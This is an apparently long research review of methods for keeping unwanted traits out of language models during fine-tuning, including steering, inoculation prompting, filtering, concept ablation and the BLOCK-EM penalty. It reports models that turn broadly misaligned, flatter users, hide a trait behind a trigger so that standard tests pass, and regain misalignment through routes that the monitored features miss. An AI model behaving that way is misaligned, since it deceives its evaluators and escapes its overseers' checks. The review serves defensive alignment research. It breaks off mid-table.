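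Reward shaping and filtering single words came closest to restoring the old rates, generally with little loss of accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Much of that success was a side effect, because correcting for bold text also reduced tables and emoji, and those reductions counted as recovery in the overall comparison. A developer who wanted fewer emoji but liked tables would judge the same result differently.

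The choice of tool mattered about as much as the choice of correction. Linear probes trained to detect one element acted more like general style detectors. Features from a sparse autoencoder were more selective, probably because the autoencoder had already split style into narrow parts, but correcting with them removed less of the formatting overall. For example, if one feature covers bold text in web-style markup and another covers it in scientific typesetting, correcting for only the first doesn't affect bold text in scientific typesetting.

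The scores were also less accurate than the formula assumes. The researchers measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most real cases and raises few false alarms. The simplest kind of direction, a difference of averages, scored 0.41 for em dashes and 0.52 for bold text. A more elaborate probe that also reads earlier tokens scored 1.00 and 0.93. These figures may be too high, because the researchers chose each detection threshold on the same synthetic text they used to measure accuracy, and real preference data would be messier.

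### Restoring refusals

The experiments on refusals covered an 8-billion-parameter model and three others. The largest had 70 billion parameters and was trained on the preference data of Tülu 3 instead of Dolci. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful answers on safety tests, then the percentage of benign requests the model complied with. A good correction lowers the first number and keeps the second high.

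| Model | Before DPO | Plain DPO | Steering | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 5.9 / 82.0 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

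Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful answers on every model. But in three of the four cases it also left the model refusing more benign requests than before DPO. Filtering looks better for many uses. When they dropped the 5% of pairs that most clearly rewarded compliance over refusal, every model gave harmful answers no more often than before DPO and complied with more benign requests. With both methods, accuracy was at most about a point below that of plain DPO. For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, so those figures are somewhat optimistic.

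Inoculation prompting did not consistently help here, and the researchers left it out. Steering also did poorly at first. They steered the model away from refusing while it trained on the chosen answers, hoping it would learn to refuse more strongly to compensate, but this weakened the refusal direction. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better, and cut harmful answers from the 70-billion-parameter model to 8.8%.

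Reward shaping can do more than filtering because a developer can raise $\lambda$ until the shaping outweighs anything in the data. But when Bhalla and colleagues used reward shaping to make Llama more playful, average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks fell by 0.3 points at the weakest setting and 10.7 at the strongest, where the model could solve almost no logic puzzles. When they applied a poetic trait only to the roughly 6,400 pairs that involved creative writing, average accuracy stayed within a point of plain DPO at every strength they tried.

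### Lessons that survive the corrections

The narrow behaviours found by the prompt-based audit were much harder to remove. Filtering out chosen answers with links removed 3.75% of the dataset but reduced invented links only from 412 to 354, still almost ten times the original number. This was the only statistically reliable improvement among the four. The strongest reward shaping reduced praise for nonsense physics from 2.18 to 1.80, compared with 1.32 before DPO.

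Removing the fan-fiction prompts had almost no effect, and one of the two filters left the score slightly higher than plain DPO did. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model had already been trained on the genre before DPO began. They suspect that related preference pairs reinforced it even after the obvious ones were removed. They attribute most of these failures to the assumption that concepts are independent. Flattering someone about their physics theory combines a topic, a tone and a judgement about whether the theory makes sense, which a single direction doesn't capture well.

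Filtering also requires a person or classifier that can recognise the examples that teach the unwanted lesson. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes cases in which a model trained on another's answers picks up its traits even after researchers have removed every document that obviously displays them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar problem in DPO, where a model learned sycophancy from pairs that didn't visibly contain it. Changing only the data or the loss failed, but it worked to control how far the model's preference for the chosen answer relied on particular internal representations.

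## How can steering towards a bad trait during training keep the model from learning it?

One of the four corrections Bhalla and colleagues tried was steering. To stop a model from learning sycophancy, the developer shifts its activations towards sycophancy while it trains on sycophantic answers, then removes the steering when training ends. Chen and colleagues introduced this method, preventative steering, in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe it as a constant "dose" of the trait. Because the steering already pushes the model towards the sycophantic answers, the parameters need to change less to produce them.

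### Building a persona vector and training with it

A persona vector is the direction that represents a character trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, built one for an "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their procedure has six steps.

1. Ask the model questions that invite the trait. Ask each one under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells the model to be evil, and again under one that tells it to be a helpful assistant.
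2. Have another language model score every answer for evil from 0 to 100. Keep a question's two answers only if the evil one scores at least 50 and the neutral one scores below 50.
3. Run the kept answers through the model and average the activations over the tokens of each answer.
4. Subtract the mean for neutral answers from the mean for evil answers to get the persona vector $v$.
5. During training, add $\varepsilon v$ to the activations at every token, after the 20th of the model's 28 layers. The vector stays fixed while the trainable parameters change.
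6. Remove the vector before using the model.

The recipe can fail at the second step. In 1,000 attempts, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, gave no answer that the judge rated as evil, and it refused nearly every time. Grant and colleagues had to build its vector by running another model's evil answers through it.

### Why supplying the trait can prevent it

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The training answers call for a trait level of 4, the model produces a level $m$ by itself, and steering adds $\varepsilon$. If the loss is the squared error, then

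$$L = (m + \varepsilon - 4)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = 2(m + \varepsilon - 4)$$

and the loss is lowest when $m = 4 - \varepsilon$.

If a model starts at $m = 0$ and is trained without steering, the gradient is −8, so training raises $m$ until it reaches 4 and the model has learned the trait. With $\varepsilon = 4$, there is no error to correct, so $m$ stays at 0. With $\varepsilon = 6$, the total is too high and the gradient is +4, so training lowers $m$ to −2. When the developer removes the steering, this last model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

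The formula gives the same end points for a model that already has the trait. If $m$ starts at 4 and steering adds another 4, training on examples of the trait brings $m$ down to 0, so the model loses the trait.

Grant and colleagues saw this kind of overshoot when the trait was optimism. The original Qwen model scored 77.7 for optimism, and ordinary training on optimistic answers raised the score to 88.7. Training on the same answers with preventative steering instead resulted in a score of 67.5, below the original.

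### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting uses a written instruction to elicit the trait during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. A group in Anthropic's fellows programme developed the same technique at about the same time.

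The technique also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on three narrow datasets, including the insecure code that had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. In support of this, they found that a prompt saying the model's code often has subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not. They also trained a model to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Prompts that relied on these invented associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned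 them.

Inoculation prompting depends on a prompt that can bring out the trait, which limits its use in practice. Riché and colleagues tested three traits that their prompts could not elicit: writing in a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech that the model refused to produce, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods on all three. Preventative steering worked for the cipher and the hate speech. Their own variant, the inoculation adapter, helped in all three cases. They train a small set of extra parameters on examples of the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second set learns from the real data. They then discard the first set.

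### How much the defences block

A comparison between steering and prompting depends on how strongly researchers apply each one. Steering becomes stronger as $\varepsilon$ rises. Grant and colleagues varied the strength of inoculation by drawing each example's prompt from a set of one to ten evil prompts, and found that smaller sets gave a stronger defence.

To match steering with inoculation, they rewrote the evil training answers in capital letters. A defence that targeted only evil would still let the model learn this harmless habit. They chose the smallest set of inoculation prompts that preserved at least half of the habit, which was three prompts, and then the steering strength that gave the closest result, $\varepsilon = 2$. On the questions used for this matching, the model scored 91.9 for evil without a defence, 37.5 with steering and 31.5 with inoculation. The share of capital letters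 fell from 99.4% to 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation.

The table shows the wider trade-off on a separate set of questions.

| Training on evil answers in capitals | Evil score | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
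| Inoculation, 10 prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Inoculation, 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation, 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

No setting both removed nearly all of the evil and kept most of the capitals. At $\varepsilon = 1.5$, steering halved the evil score to 45.7 and kept about four fifths of the habit of writing in capitals. That may be the best compromise here, but the evil score is still very bad. About a third of each model's answers scored 50 or more for evil after training on the evil answers in ordinary type, even at the matched strengths.

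The same problem affects McGrath's pirate example. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen on answers in pirate dialect, both defences kept pirate speech at zero. But when those answers were also in capitals, the model used only 2–3% capital letters with the defences at their reported settings, compared with 86% without a defence. The defences could therefore also block something else that a developer wanted the model to learn from the pirate texts.

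These results look much less selective than those of Tan and colleagues, and Grant and colleagues traced much of the gap to the training recipe. The recipe Grant's group used computes the loss on the prompt as well as the answer. With this recipe and Spanish answers translated from English, inoculating against Spanish preserved only 35% of the capitals. Computing the loss on the answers alone raised this to 92%, and Tan and colleagues' full recipe raised it to 98%. But that full recipe preserved only 58% when the model had written the Spanish answers itself. A developer would therefore have to measure the side effects for each new dataset and recipe.

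Riché and colleagues made a broader comparison across nine combinations of model, data and traits. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting had better trade-offs than concept ablation fine-tuning or a penalty for drifting from the original model. Inoculation adapters did somewhat better still, but the results were too uncertain to say by how much.

### Unrelated vectors and existing traits

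Grant and colleagues tested whether adding any constant vector would work, since the model could learn to be evil only when the addition is present. Replacing the evil vector with others of the same length gave little protection. The model still acquired 98% of the undefended evil score with a random vector and 95% with a sycophancy vector. Single prompts that stated a random fact or asked for neutrality did just as badly. Prompts asking for sycophancy varied widely, leaving evil scores from 12.1 to 84.0.

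Steering and inoculation differ most when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen on evil answers until it scored 91.7, then trained it on the same answers again. Compared with a second round without a defence, steering at $\varepsilon = 2$ lowered the final score by 61.0 points, and inoculation with three prompts lowered it by 0.7. Steering at $\varepsilon = 9$ lowered it by 88.4 points, while no set of one to ten inoculation prompts lowered it by more than 1.6.

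As in the toy case, the final score depended on $\varepsilon$ and hardly at all on whether the model began with the trait. Inoculation has less effect when the model already has the trait, because a model that already writes evil answers predicts them well, and adding the prompt barely changes its errors or, therefore, its training. Steering makes the model express the trait more strongly than the data do, which creates a new error for training to correct.

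Prompts did a little better on a milder case, where the starting score was 34.3. A second round of training ended at 30.3 with no defense, an average of 25.5 with a single fixed prompt, and 2.1 with steering.

### What happens to the gradient

Grant and colleagues also measured which way training pushes the activations. At each token they took the downhill direction, $-\partial L/\partial h$, and computed its cosine with the evil vector:

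$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\, v\right)$$

A positive $C$ means training pushes the activations towards evil, and a negative $C$ means it pushes them away from evil. The values are close to zero because the activations have thousands of dimensions and most of the gradient lies in other directions.

Before training, the average push towards evil on evil answers was 0.0122. Adding the evil vector reversed it to −0.0214, while the inoculation prompts reduced it to 0.0023. Adding a random vector also made training push against that vector, but it did not reverse the push towards evil.

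The models differed in the same way after training. With no vector or prompt present, the steered model's activations were 7.0 units further from evil than the original model's. The inoculated model's were 2.2 units closer, and the undefended model's were 5.7 units closer.

To test whether this part of the gradient matters, Grant and colleagues edited it directly at the output of every layer. They forced it to point away from evil or towards evil, or removed it. The table gives evil scores after one pass through the evil answers, instead of the usual three.

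| Edit to the gradient along the evil vector | No defence | Steering | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Forced away from evil | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forced towards evil | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

Forcing the gradient towards evil produced an evil score of 97.7 even when the training answers were harmless. Similar edits along a random direction made almost no difference to an undefended model. The direction of the push along the evil vector can therefore determine whether the model acquires the trait.

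The bottom row shows that this explanation leaves much unexplained. Removing the push had almost no effect on an undefended model, which supports McGrath's report that such projections work poorly. McGrath's example was a projection at a single layer. Here the researchers removed the direction at every layer, and the model still learned to be evil, presumably through other directions. Removing the direction also made steering less effective, though steering still worked, and it did not change the effect of inoculation.

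The forced edits are too crude to use as a training method. Forcing the gradient towards evil cut the coherence of the undefended model's answers from 89.4 to 31.0 on a 100-point scale. Forcing it away from evil did much less damage in one pass, but after three passes the model produced only gibberish.

### Why the mechanism is still unclear

The usual account of both inoculation and steering is that they explain the trait away, which should make evil answers easier for the model to predict. Inoculation did lower the average loss on evil answers, from 3.703 to 3.358, but steering with the evil vector at $\varepsilon = 2$ raised it to 3.968. A random vector raised the loss about as much but did not protect the model, while the evil vector did.

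The toy case shows how steering can work while raising the loss. For a model at $m = 0$, the loss $(\varepsilon - 4)^2$ falls until $\varepsilon$ reaches 4 and then rises, and at that point the push on $m$ changes from upwards to downwards. Grant and colleagues derive the same link for a real model. Because steering adds $\varepsilon v$ at every token,

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \cdot v$$

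The loss stops falling exactly when the total push along $v$ changes sign. In Qwen, the loss was lowest at $\varepsilon = 0.75$, and the measured cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The loss and the gradient may therefore both reflect the same change in the model's errors.

But the toy case would predict complete prevention at about $\varepsilon = 0.75$, whereas Qwen still reached an evil score of 63.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$. A single number cannot represent all the ways a large model can learn a trait. This fits the finding that removing the push along one direction is not enough.

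The size of the reversal also does not predict how well a defence works. Steering reversed the gradient or strengthened its push away from the trait for all six traits and all four models in the main comparison. Yet on Llama-3.1-8B, steering left an evil score of 55.8, while inoculation shifted the gradient much less and left a score of 0.9. For hallucination in Qwen, steering reversed the gradient strongly but lowered the trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

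Inoculation also works differently from steering. Grant and colleagues measured the average change that the evil prompts caused in each layer's activations and added these changes as steering vectors. The resulting model resisted the trait, but its gradients were less similar to inoculation's than the undefended model's gradients were. They conclude that neither method is fully explained yet. The cosine is still a useful test to run before training, and it takes little compute. For example, it correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would do little against evil.

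### Traits that stay behind a trigger

A low score after training may also mean that the model has learned to show the trait only in some contexts. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven inoculation experiments and found that this context-dependence explains part of the effect in at least some of them. In one, a prompt about an unrelated persona, a chess player, partly suppressed emergent misalignment. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait as well. Using thousands of rewordings of the prompt usually restored the wanted trait, but in most cases more of the unwanted trait also came back.

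The hidden trait can reappear when the model is in use. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers or including reasoning in the examples reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation can be worthwhile, and Anthropic has used it in production reinforcement learning to limit the harm from reward hacking.

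The results of preventative steering also depend on the system prompt, even though the method adds no special sentence to the training data. Grant and colleagues normally tested their models with the system prompt they had used in training. When they changed it, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Testing with only the new prompt would have made both defences look nearly perfect.

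### Learning new facts and training on harmless data

Preventative steering may be more useful when the data are good but have a bad side effect. When a model learns new facts, it may also become more willing to state things it doesn't know, because a true fact it has never seen looks much like an invented one. The method's developers tested this in a follow-up experiment with 1,000 facts newer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training data, each phrased as 20 question-and-answer pairs.

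Ordinary training raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Steering the finished model away from hallucination brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and kept accuracy at 79%. It also preserved performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, whereas steering the finished model reduced it.

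This success contrasts with the weak result for hallucination in Grant and colleagues' experiments. Their training answers were full of hallucinations, and they steered at one layer, while the follow-up used true facts and steered at every layer. Either difference could explain the gap, and neither group tested them separately.

The developers also tried the method on data that didn't teach the unwanted traits, including ordinary medical answers and answers the model had written itself. Evil stayed at zero, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The toy case predicts this, since steering towards a trait on data that don't teach it pushes the trait below its starting level. MMLU scores hardly changed, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it would not reveal the loss of a harmless habit such as writing in capitals.

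## Can blocking chosen features stop a narrow lesson from spreading?

Preventative steering supplies an unwanted trait during training so that the model doesn't have to learn it. A developer can instead block the features that produce the trait, so that training can't make use of them. To do this for emergent misalignment, the developer has to know which features produce it.

### Persona features

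Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked in GPT-4o for features that make a narrow lesson spread. They trained copies of the model on wrong answers in a single subject, then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after training. In one example of the spread, from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice and then answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank."

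One feature's activation rose much more after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal or a fictional villain, so the researchers called it the "misaligned persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers. Steering away from it almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but worked less well on a model trained to give bad legal information.

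Other features became less active during the same training. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the 1,000 whose activity fell most. Many of the useful ones concerned giving advice or answering questions. The feature that fell furthest is normally very active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model.

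Turning down many of these assistant features in the original model did little to make it misaligned, whereas changing the persona features could make a model more or less misaligned. Dupré la Tour therefore describes the persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it. A developer could try to stop the persona features from growing, the assistant features from shrinking, or both.

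### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

A model can learn to give bad medical advice by becoming a bad adviser in general, or by becoming one only when the question is medical. The training data fit both. Here is an invented example in which the badness of an answer to a medical question is

$$s = kg + n$$

where $g$ is how far training turns up an existing "bad adviser" feature, $k$ is that feature's effect on the answer, and $n$ is a new habit confined to medical questions. The gradient for $g$ is $k$ times the gradient for $n$, so training changes $g$ faster whenever $k$ is above 1. If $k = 3$, both start at zero and the data call for $s = 10$, training ends at $g = 3$ and $n = 1$. The general feature then supplies 9 of the 10 units of badness, and it supplies them on every other subject too. If the developer holds $g$ at zero, $n$ rises to 10 and the bad advice stays medical.

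Soligo, Turner and colleagues have argued that real models face a similar imbalance. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, summarise their view: broad misalignment has a lower loss and is more stable than the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

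Drake and Eberstadt measured the pull toward a misaligned persona directly in Qwen2.5-32B. They built a persona direction from the difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then checked how the training loss changed as they moved the activations along it. Before training, the slope on insecure code was −0.52 along the persona direction and about zero along a random one, so moving toward the persona made insecure code easier to predict. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of this pull had nothing to do with security flaws.

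The training method also affected how much the lesson spread. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose rank limits how complex the change can be. Training on insecure code with LoRA made 3.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% when Drake and Eberstadt updated all the parameters on the same data. As the LoRA rank increased from 1 to 64, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while the model generally got better at the narrow task of writing insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank add-on uses the persona because it lacks the capacity to build a dedicated circuit.

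That explanation doesn't cover every dataset. Training on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned even when all the parameters could change. Drake and Eberstadt think this is because medical advice is closer to general misalignment in the model's internals than code is.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the closer a test prompt's activations were to the average training prompt's before training, the more evil the model's answer was afterwards. The average rank correlation between distance and how evil the answer was came to −0.73. A system prompt that asked for an evil persona produced no such pattern. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil character. That conclusion is a problem for any method that relies on finding and blocking a single "evil" direction.

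### Ablating a direction during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The developer first looks through a sparse autoencoder's features, or the main directions along which activations vary, and picks those that represent unwanted concepts. During training, the developer ablates the chosen directions in every forward pass. The later layers never receive a signal along these directions, so training can't lower the loss by strengthening that signal. The developer removes the ablation after training. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

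Drake and Eberstadt got a smaller but clear effect by ablating only their persona direction. They found that 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction. The model also kept most of the narrow lesson, since 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. Two repeats gave similar results.

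In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers under a prompt describing a reckless speaker and under one describing a careful speaker, then used the differences in its activations to find a small group of directions. Ablating these directions at three layers during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while ablating random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was training on, and its score for that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.

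That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that improves all the answers will lower it. Even so, the model didn't learn the narrow lesson, so this isn't a case of the lesson staying narrow. That would be fine for a developer who wants nothing from the bad data, but such a developer would have little reason to train on it.

Nadaf also projected the same directions out of the weight gradient and left the activations alone. This had no effect: 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the projection. McGrath and Grant's group also found that gradient projection failed.

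Steering away from the persona during training can be worse than not steering. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, steering this way raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 19% to 28%. The toy case for preventative steering predicts this. If fitting the data requires a trait level of 4 and steering subtracts 2, the model has to learn a level of 6, and it keeps the extra 2 when the steering ends.

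Drake and Eberstadt take the result as a warning against removing the direction when the data are openly harmful. The warning is well supported for steering away from the direction, but much less so for ablation. Ablation does not give the model the same incentive to strengthen the signal, because it sets the signal to zero however strong it is. Nadaf's ablation also prevented misalignment from training on openly bad advice, although with LoRA and in a different model.

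Choosing the wrong direction is a more general danger. Li, Dai and colleagues compared the misalignment directions that different datasets produced in Olmo 3.1 32B. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.04). Ablating the insecure-code direction from the model already trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Concept ablation can also have too little effect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), ablating five directions at a middle layer during training only modestly reduced the traces that narrow training leaves in a model.

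### How BLOCK-EM finds its features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) leave the chosen features in place and add a training penalty that applies when the features go past their original level. Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, applied to the output of layer 20 of 32. They first train a copy of the model to be misaligned, using 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, then search in three stages for the features responsible for the misalignment.

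1. Run the original and misaligned models on 44 test prompts and average each feature's activity. Keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. Steer with each feature separately. Push the original model in the direction the feature moved during training, and push the misaligned model the other way. Score the feature by how much misalignment it causes in the first and removes from the second, and keep up to 40 from each group.
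3. Vary the steering strength for each remaining feature, and find the strongest setting at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Compare the features at these settings and keep the best 20.

In the main experiments, a feature had to be able to both cause and remove misalignment, and the final ranking depended only on how much misalignment it removed.

The second and third stages take far more work than the first, but they are necessary. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and blocking the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. Many features evidently change alongside misalignment without causing much of it.

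### The one-sided penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then train the original model again with an extra loss term. Let $z_{t,k}$ be the value of feature $k$ at token $t$ in the model being trained, and $z^0_{t,k}$ its value in a frozen copy that reads the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rose in the misaligned model and $K^-$ those that fell. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \text{ReLU}(z_{t,k} - z^0_{t,k})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \text{ReLU}(z^0_{t,k} - z_{t,k})^2\right]$$

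where $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the tokens of the training answers. If a feature in $K^+$ has the value 2 in the frozen copy and 3.5 in the trained model, it adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the penalty. If its value in the trained model is 1.2, it adds nothing. For a feature in $K^-$, only a fall below the frozen value counts.

The model can therefore still use a villain-related feature as much as it did before, for instance when it reads a villain's lines in a novel. Ablation would remove even that use during training. But gradients flow through the autoencoder here, so the model may learn to lower the penalty without behaving any better.

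Using only $K^+$ or only $K^-$ in the penalty gave weaker protection, as did randomly swapping features between the two. This fits OpenAI's finding that misalignment involves a rise in some features and a fall in others.

### Results after one pass through the data

After one pass through the financial data without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to 29 new prompts were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the rate fell to 21%, with almost no incoherent answers. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$ it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The model still gave bad financial advice at most settings, as the experiment required.

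*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate can depend heavily on the judge and the threshold, and can make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparent rapid recovery from misalignment was largely due to differences in answer length. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reduce the risks the first paper describes by using two judges and counting incoherence and refusals separately. Even if every incoherent answer at the strongest setting were counted as misaligned, the total would be about 15%, still far below 40%.

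Some of the incoherence seems to come from the later layers. The penalty is computed at layer 20, so it sends no gradient to layers 21 to 32, which can adapt and partly undo its effect. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also reused the 20 features, without a new search, while training on six other datasets, five with different kinds of bad advice and one with code containing security holes. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by 4.14% in relative terms. The full procedure also worked on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a new set of features for each model.

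This transfer matters because the search must start from a misaligned model. If the features worked only on the data that revealed them, a developer would have to cause each problem before preventing it. The result seems to conflict with Li, Dai and colleagues' finding that misalignment directions differ between datasets. The features may transfer anyway because a set of 20 can cover several directions at once. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that protection improved as they added features, with a sharp gain at about 13. The three features added just before that gain did little when blocked alone, so the gain came from the set as a whole.

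Larger sets of features did better in some tests. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that blocking 42 features reduced misalignment by 95% to 98% and improved performance on the narrow tasks, but they give inconsistent figures for this variant.

The BLOCK-EM paper also compares its method with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering the finished model and a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than any of them for a given loss of narrow performance. The comparison didn't include concept ablation fine-tuning, the most similar method, so it doesn't show whether penalising growth works better than ablation.

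### Misalignment returns with longer training

All these results come from a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. After two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again, and a developer watching only those features would have missed the misalignment.

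Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations, which could all be partly true.

**The features may have changed meaning.** The autoencoder stays fixed while the model changes, so a feature that once stood for a bad persona might come to stand for something else. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because the autoencoder could still reconstruct the layer's activations accurately after two passes. This is fairly weak evidence, because a feature's role in producing behaviour could change even if the features still describe the activations well.

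**The later layers can't produce the misalignment by themselves.** They depend on a signal already present at layer 20. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether layers 21 to 32 had learned to produce misaligned answers from harmless activations at layer 20. When they froze these layers, misalignment still returned. In a second test, they ran the misaligned model and, for each token it generated, replaced its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherence and only 2% refusals, even though the later layers still had their trained parameters.

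**Earlier layers can bypass the blocked features.** The signal could pass through layer 20 along directions that the 20 features don't cover. To look for such directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model whose misalignment had returned. They found 20 features that could still cause and remove misalignment, though less strongly than the first set, with an average score of 14% compared with the first set's 24%. Blocking 100 features drawn from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during longer training.

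The evidence favours this third explanation, mostly because the replacement test gave such a clear result. The experiment with 100 features is weaker evidence than it seems, because in shorter runs the number of blocked features mattered much more than which search had found them. The improvement may therefore come from blocking more features rather than from the new ones in particular. But that would also suggest that the original 20 left too many routes open.

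### When blocking has to fight training

BLOCK-EM's results after one pass support Nanda's argument that an intervention can work as long as getting around it is harder than learning an acceptable alternative. Here the alternative was the narrow lesson, which the model learned with only a modest rise in training loss.

Misalignment returned later, so this advantage may be temporary. After a model has learned the narrow lesson, training can still push it towards the broad one if that would lower the loss a little further. The penalty raised the loss modestly, which suggests there was still room to lower it, and with more updates the model found a way to do so. Goodfire's rule was to change the setup until the loss no longer favours the unwanted lesson. BLOCK-EM does this only for the 20 features it penalises, so the task loss can still favour misalignment through other features as much as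 before.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements provide some evidence about when a block might last. They trained all of Qwen2.5-32B's parameters on each of four datasets, then measured how strongly the loss still depended on the persona direction.

| Training data | Size of the loss slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
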